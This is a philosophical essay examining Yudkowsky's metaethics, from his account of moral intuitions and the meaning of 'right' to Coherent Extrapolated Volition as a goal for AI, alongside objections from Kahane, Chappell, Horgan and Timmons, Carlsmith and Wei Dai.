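Huemer especially trusts formal intuitions, such as the principle that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Few people have strong feelings about these principles, and our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning. But such principles alone don't determine what is good or bad. A morality also needs some intuition about what matters, and the most obvious candidates are ones that selection would have favoured. Guy Kahane (2014) pressed this point against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argued that evolution discredits special concern for oneself and one's family but not universal benevolence. Kahane replied that if their argument succeeds, we must also give up the belief that suffering is bad.

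One easier case appears in *The Meaning of Right*, where Yudkowsky imagines someone who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and calls this his moral intuition. Yudkowsky answers that there is no general rule to obey your intuitions. The man treats his intuition as an authority. Someone who says that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent also relies on an intuition, about harm and consent, but offers it as an argument to weigh against others.

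Given this distinction, the man's disgust has no authority, but that doesn't show he is wrong. He could stop mentioning his feelings and just say that interracial marriage is wrong, which would also be an appeal to intuition. Other things he probably believes count against his view, such as that adults may choose whom they marry and that his disgust at other people's food gives him no right to forbid it. His reaction is also suspect by Huemer's tests, because it varies between cultures and favours his own group.

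Yudkowsky would leave that evidence out of most arguments. He thinks very few people have a legitimate reason to mention intuitions, and his example is programmers trying to build a benevolent AI. This is too strict. A man who finds out that he learned his disgust from his neighbours has good reason to trust it less, even though, as Yudkowsky argued in "The Genetic Fallacy", the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is justified.

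He might not give up his disgust. If he cared little about consent or equal treatment, he could examine his values thoroughly and still keep it. Yudkowsky's main example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery, which shows that people can come to reject something their ancestors took for granted, though we call it progress by the standards we ended up with.

### Joy and sorrow

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky asks why you should not accept that joy is preferable to sorrow, other things being equal. He means this as part of what you are asking when you ask what is truly right, not just as a personal preference. He allows that you may later find grounds to criticise it.

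One commenter objected that "why not" is never good enough, and that anyone who wants a proposition accepted should say why. Yudkowsky can't dismiss this, because in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* he writes that everything, without exception, needs justification. But he also allows justifications to form loops. The reader can therefore justify the belief about joy by testing it against their other beliefs, and doesn't have to prove it before they start reasoning.

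It is harder to see how someone could reject a belief that is part of the question itself. Being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means, so someone who claims to have met a married bachelor has misused the word. If "joy is better than sorrow" is part of what "right" means in the same way, someone who rejects it is no longer talking about what is right.

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau defend something like this stronger reading in *The moral fixed points* (2014). They argue that certain substantive moral claims are true in virtue of our moral concepts, and that any system of moral norms for beings like us, in worlds like ours, must include them. One such claim is that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. If they are right, morality could not be about just anything, and a debunker who supposes otherwise has misunderstood the word "morality". Vavova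 finds this view plausible for the claim that pain is bad.

Daan Evers and Bart Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object that the view wrongly implies that error theorists are conceptually deficient. Mackie is a difficult case for the view because he seems to have understood the moral judgements he rejected as well as his opponents did.

Yudkowsky says that nothing in his starting point is unquestionable, so the belief about joy can't be a fixed point. It could still help define the question, even if someone could reject it without changing the subject. Chemists once thought atoms were indivisible, and the word itself comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". When physicists split the atom, they didn't conclude that chemists had been talking about something else, because most of what chemists believed about atoms was still true. Davidson's argument likewise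 allows people to give up any one belief about a subject if they keep enough of the others. Suppose an ascetic decides that joy is worthless but still cares about honesty, fairness and cruelty. She is still talking about what is right, so most people disagree with her and can argue with her about it.

On this looser reading, Yudkowsky can hold both claims. But while Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could use a fixed point against someone who doubts all our moral intuitions at once, he can't then use the belief about joy in that way.

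The words "other things being equal" also make the belief easy to keep. A torturer's joy in his work is no counterexample if the victim's suffering outweighs it. Yudkowsky thinks that every part of rightness can be outweighed in this way. He would not think it right to drag the child off the railway tracks if doing so made everyone on Earth unable to love.

Street's discussion of pain suggests another reason why the belief seems hard to give up. On a definition she finds plausible, a sensation is a pain only if the creature feeling it has some urge to avoid or stop it. If a drug made a patient enjoy the sensation, it would no longer be pain. Joy may be similar, since we would hardly call a state joy if the person in it didn't welcome it at all. That comes close to making joy preferable by definition, but only for the person who feels it. It doesn't follow that a stranger's joy gives you any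 reason to act, and a morality needs such reasons too.

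## What "right" refers to, and how extrapolated volition builds on it

"Could Anything Be Right?" leaves open what would make a revised intuition better than the old one. Yudkowsky answered that question eleven days later, on 29 July 2008, in *The Meaning of Right*. In his view, "right" refers to one enormous computation, which he calls the rightness-function, and people's brains already run it imperfectly whenever they judge an act.

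Yudkowsky explains the idea with a simple machine for saving children's lives. The machine works forwards from its possible actions, marking every situation it could bring about, and backwards from situations in which the child lives, marking whatever leads to them. Where the marks meet, it has a plan, which it carries out. If this machine had a word "should", the word would stand for "leads to the child living". A person's standard covers far more, including whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice was done, and much else that nobody could list. It also includes every argument that would change the person's mind if they heard it.

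Because the starting point includes those arguments, it is also a standard for judging a person's present values. Those values only approximate what he would conclude after hearing all the arguments, so he can be wrong about what is right, much as he can get a long sum wrong. For example, a slave owner who would have freed his slaves after hearing the right argument was mistaken by a standard he already had.

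On this view, moral judgements can be true even though rightness is not a physical property of acts. Yudkowsky imagines people who can't count but who see at a glance what remains when you divide a group of objects into fives, so seventeen stones look to them like two. Nothing on the stones marks this remainder, but anyone who says that seventeen stones look like three is wrong. The definition also means that Street's dilemma doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's view.

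### The murder pill

Yudkowsky says that "right" doesn't mean "whatever I want". If it did, killing would become right once someone slipped you a pill that made you want to kill people, but he says it would still be wrong.

On the simple theory, "right" refers to whatever standards the speaker has at the time, so taking the pill changes whether killing is right. Yudkowsky instead fixes the standards as the ones you have now. When you ask today whether killing would be right after you took the pill, you are judging by your current standards, and the answer is no. Applying your later standards only predicts what you would think then. A person who cares about other people's lives therefore has a reason to refuse the pill, even if he knows he would be perfectly content after taking it.

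The pill is an easy case because it changes your values without any reasoning. But an argument can also change your values, and the rightness-function includes the arguments that would move you. Yudkowsky therefore needs to distinguish good arguments from words that change your values as the pill does, without giving you good reasons. He says that what counts as an argument is itself part of the function, but this helps only if the function gives a definite answer to that question.

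Yudkowsky also uses the function to reply to G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that goodness can't be the same thing as any natural property. Moore thought that if goodness were identical to pleasure, for example, it wouldn't make sense to ask "This is pleasant, but is it good?", yet it does. Yudkowsky replies that if you replace "good" with what it stands for, "Why is happiness good?" becomes "Why does happiness match a list that begins with happiness, survival and justice?", which is like asking why 4 = 4. If someone asks why the whole function is right, the answer is "A=A", because "right" and the function refer to the same computation. The question feels open only because nobody can write the function out and see the match.

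This is a good explanation of why the question feels open to people who don't fully know their own values. Moore's defenders think it would stay open even for someone who knew them fully.

### The Pebblesorters

Other minds could run different functions. Yudkowsky's example is the Pebblesorters, an invented species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps that each contain a prime number of pebbles. They object to a heap of 38, because 38 is 2 × 19, and are satisfied when someone splits it into two heaps of 19. They see no point in music, since it doesn't help anyone sort pebbles.

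Later in the series, Yudkowsky used the Pebblesorters to answer the charge that he was a moral relativist. He calls their standard "p-right". Splitting the heap is p-right and saving a child is right, but neither act is both. Humans and Pebblesorters could agree on all of this, so neither side need be mistaken. Yudkowsky also holds that humans really are better than Pebblesorters, who are only p-better than humans. He says he takes the human side because it is right, not because it is human. He gives a similar answer to Werking's complaint that evolved intuitions are arbitrary. We call something arbitrary when it needs a justification and has none, which he thinks is true of sorting pebbles but not of saving lives.

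One reader objected that the argument works equally well with the human and Pebblesorter terms swapped, and that this made it relativism. Another thought morality was supposed to settle conflicts between groups with different interests, and wrote that without a shared standard, whoever had the bigger guns or built AI first would win.

Human morality can still guide humans in such a conflict. It may well forbid them to wipe out the Pebblesorters or rewire their brains, but it can't give the Pebblesorters a reason to show the same restraint. Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry, but he thinks the two species are asking different questions, whereas an ordinary relativist thinks one moral question can have different true answers for different groups.

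### Two peoples with one word

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, the philosopher Richard Chappell restated the theory in terms of rigid designators, Kripke's term for expressions that refer to the same thing whatever situation we use them to describe. For example, "water" still refers to H₂O when we imagine a planet whose lakes contain something else. On Chappell's reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things like happiness and justice. The word has that meaning only because the speaker desires those things, or would desire them after some suitable idealisation. If Chappell had a killer's deepest desires, murder would still be wrong, but he would speak a slightly different language, in which the sentence "Murder is right" was true.

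Chappell thought this was a clever way to keep moral truth fixed, but he rejected it. He imagined Bob, who opposes abortion, and Jane, who defends it, whose views no further information or argument would change. They still seem to disagree about abortion, but on Yudkowsky's theory they are talking about different things. Chappell also found it implausible that people could know in advance that their own fundamental values were right, just from how the word "right" gets its meaning. Other readers replied that people know their own values poorly, which leaves plenty of room for error and dispute. Chappell answered that this wouldn't explain how two people who knew their values perfectly and reasoned without mistakes could still disagree.

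Yudkowsky accepted this consequence, writing in the same debate that people who use "should" to refer to different facts only appear to disagree.

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a test for theories of this type. They adapted Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. When someone there says "Water isn't H₂O", he doesn't contradict us, because his word refers to XYZ. On *Moral* Twin Earth, people use "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame one another. Suppose our judgements, fully corrected, would follow the consequences of acts, while theirs would follow strict duties, because they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. We say it is right to kill one person to save five, and they say it isn't. Horgan and Timmons expect us to see a real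 disagreement about what is right, but Yudkowsky's theory implies that both peoples are speaking the truth.

Moral Twin Earth is a harder case for Yudkowsky than the Pebblesorters. Humans don't argue about heaps of pebbles, so it seems natural to say the Pebblesorters have a different subject. The people of Moral Twin Earth are discussing killing, and they use "right" for the same purpose as we do. Yudkowsky could say that they are in conflict with us but don't disagree with us, since in a shared hospital the two peoples would want incompatible things done. But people who merely want incompatible things don't usually accuse each other of error, and these two peoples would. Horgan and Timmons's case therefore counts against his account of what "right" means.

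How much this matters for arguments between humans depends on how far humans differ. If everyone would reach the same verdicts after hearing every argument, they share one function and their moral disputes are genuine. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky hopes that humans largely do share one. If three people find a pie, the thought of taking a third each will occur to all of them. If one is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, fairness still means thirds, regardless of what he can be persuaded to accept. In other disputes, people may be arguing from rough approximations of what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Yudkowsky allows that those final beliefs might be no closer to each other.

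### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) had already designed a goal for an AI around the same hope in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on those wishes where they agree. The 2008 essay gives a reason for beginning with human wishes. A programmer who leaves the whole moral question to the machine runs into the regress of procedures. Since "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," as the 2004 paper put it, somebody has to write in a starting point.

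The AI would estimate people's "volition", meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions, but his volition is for box B. Now suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, when in fact Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. With less of it, he would be horrified by his plan, so Steve's death is not part of his volition. The AI would also have to model how people would mature further together, since nobody develops their values in isolation.

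The extrapolation would include the wishes of everyone alive, about six billion people at the time, and give the programmers' wishes no extra weight. Yudkowsky reached this rule by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. Neither side would want the other to write its own doctrine into the AI, but both could accept one that extrapolated everyone's wishes.

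Yudkowsky considered extrapolating each person's volition separately, but thought this would lock in the programmers' rules about how individuals may affect one another. A collective process could later choose an individual one, but not the reverse. He also worried that a six-month-old's wishes, extrapolated alone, might not include becoming a human adult.

Three quantities describe how reliable an extrapolation is:

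- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when he would reject the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

Wishes cohere when many people strongly share them, with little spread or muddle and little strong opposition. A firm wish held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky thinks that if our incomprehensibly advanced future selves would probably value cheesecake greatly, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Before he finished the paper, he had doubts about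 building these rules in from the start, because an AI that begins by requiring compromise might never be able to adopt a better rule.

When humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, the AI should leave the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should consult a programmer or shut down safely, and must not guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent.

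A coherent result could also be terrible. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people cared about kindness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might then let anyone with a powerful computer create conscious beings and torture them, or might vote to exclude the 20%. He refused to rule this out with a list of rights, because he expected that if he wrote ten, at least three would be wrong. He preferred an off switch, and considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could try perhaps three designs, and choosing one would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

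### Would people agree?

CEV assumes something that the essay doesn't, which is that people who start in different places will come together on enough to act on.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for hope. Some disagreements depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct, and others come from impulses that people would prefer not to have. He also argues that hatreds cancel out, because Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

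In a simplified sum, opposing hatreds cancel only when the groups are the same size. Suppose every person in two hostile groups counts +1 for their own group's welfare and −1 for the other's. With equal groups, the total for each is zero, and a few people who love everybody make both totals positive. If one group is nine times the size of the other, the smaller group's total is 1 − 9 = −8 for each of its members, and a few people who love everybody can't make it positive. A small minority would need extrapolation to remove the hatred itself.

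Extrapolation may also push people apart. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a LessWrong post, argues that people's ideas of who they wish they were are abstract and vary widely, so coherence gets harder the further you extrapolate. A reader suggested finding humanity's common wishes first and extrapolating those. Another post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a certain mathematical pattern would develop. Education could turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the scientist, but it isn't obvious that this would reveal what he had wanted all along.

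### Which idealisation?

A further assumption is that there is one correct way to idealise a person. Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there may not be. He examines the view that something is valuable for you because an idealised version of you would value it. Some form of this view had been his best guess about metaethics.

Suppose a certain novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but you learn that reading it would turn you into an egoist. The novel is like a pill that changes your values, except that it works through words. Would your ideal self read it? After reading it, you would say it had shown you a better way to live, but if you never read it, you could call it brainwashing. There is no independent moral truth to settle the question.

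Giving the ideal self all the facts doesn't settle it either. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers intricate patterns of light to happy puppies and can't explain why. Had galaxy Joe learned the same facts in a different order, he might have had other values. Carlsmith could use his present attitudes to choose how to idealise himself, but they conflict, and this would treat his views about idealisation procedures as beyond error. Using his idealised attitudes would be circular, and almost any procedure can produce attitudes that approve of it. For example, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

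Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2004. He wrote that you can't define wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser, so the extrapolation has to start from your present judgement and proceed in steps. He also admitted that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and said he wouldn't mind as long as each was a good place to live. CEV can therefore work with several acceptable idealisations. The problem is more serious for his theory of meaning, because if a person's values could develop in several equally good ways, "right" doesn't refer to a single computation.

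Carlsmith grants that the possible ideal selves might agree on a lot. Hardly any of them would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so we can be confident that those would be mistakes. Where they differ, he thinks we have to choose which ones to listen to. He also thinks we would still be free to reject an ideal self even if every procedure produced it.

### Building on an unsettled theory

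By June 2022 Yudkowsky no longer thought CEV was feasible for a first attempt at advanced AI. In a list of reasons to expect such attempts to end in catastrophe, he wrote that human values were too complicated to teach a machine correctly on the first try. This engineering objection doesn't change the philosophy behind CEV.

The philosophy worries Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai (2025) recalls how, as an intern with no experience of such work, he quickly broke a random number generator that its inventor had confidently planned to use in a product. Cryptographers learn from cases like this not to rely on their own untested designs. Philosophers rarely get such clear refutations, so Dai thinks they have even more reason for caution. He objects to building consequential systems that depend on new metaethical theories,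 not to the theories themselves. If there are objective moral truths, an AI that follows human values may have the wrong goal, and if there aren't, an AI designed to find them could be disastrous.

In a separate discussion, Dai said that Yudkowsky had been too confident in his own metaethics. He thought it was a bad plan to solve such problems by a deadline and put the answers into an AI while most professional philosophers disagreed. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had got some important basics right and that he knew of no better foundation. Another asked why the majority view should matter to someone who thinks academic philosophy rewards the wrong things, but conceded that being sure others are wrong is different from being sure you are right. Under Dai's original post, a reader asked him to write the "standard library" people should use instead. Dai answered that nobody could, because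 philosophers have only a collection of incompatible theories.

He recommends looking for designs that would turn out acceptably whichever theory is true, and supporting a pause in AI development. Yudkowsky tried to make CEV robust in this way. If some chain of moral reasoning would convince every open-minded human, the extrapolation should find it, so CEV would follow objective moral truths, but only those that people could come to accept. A realist who rejects Yudkowsky's argument about the stone tablet therefore has no reason to think CEV is safe.
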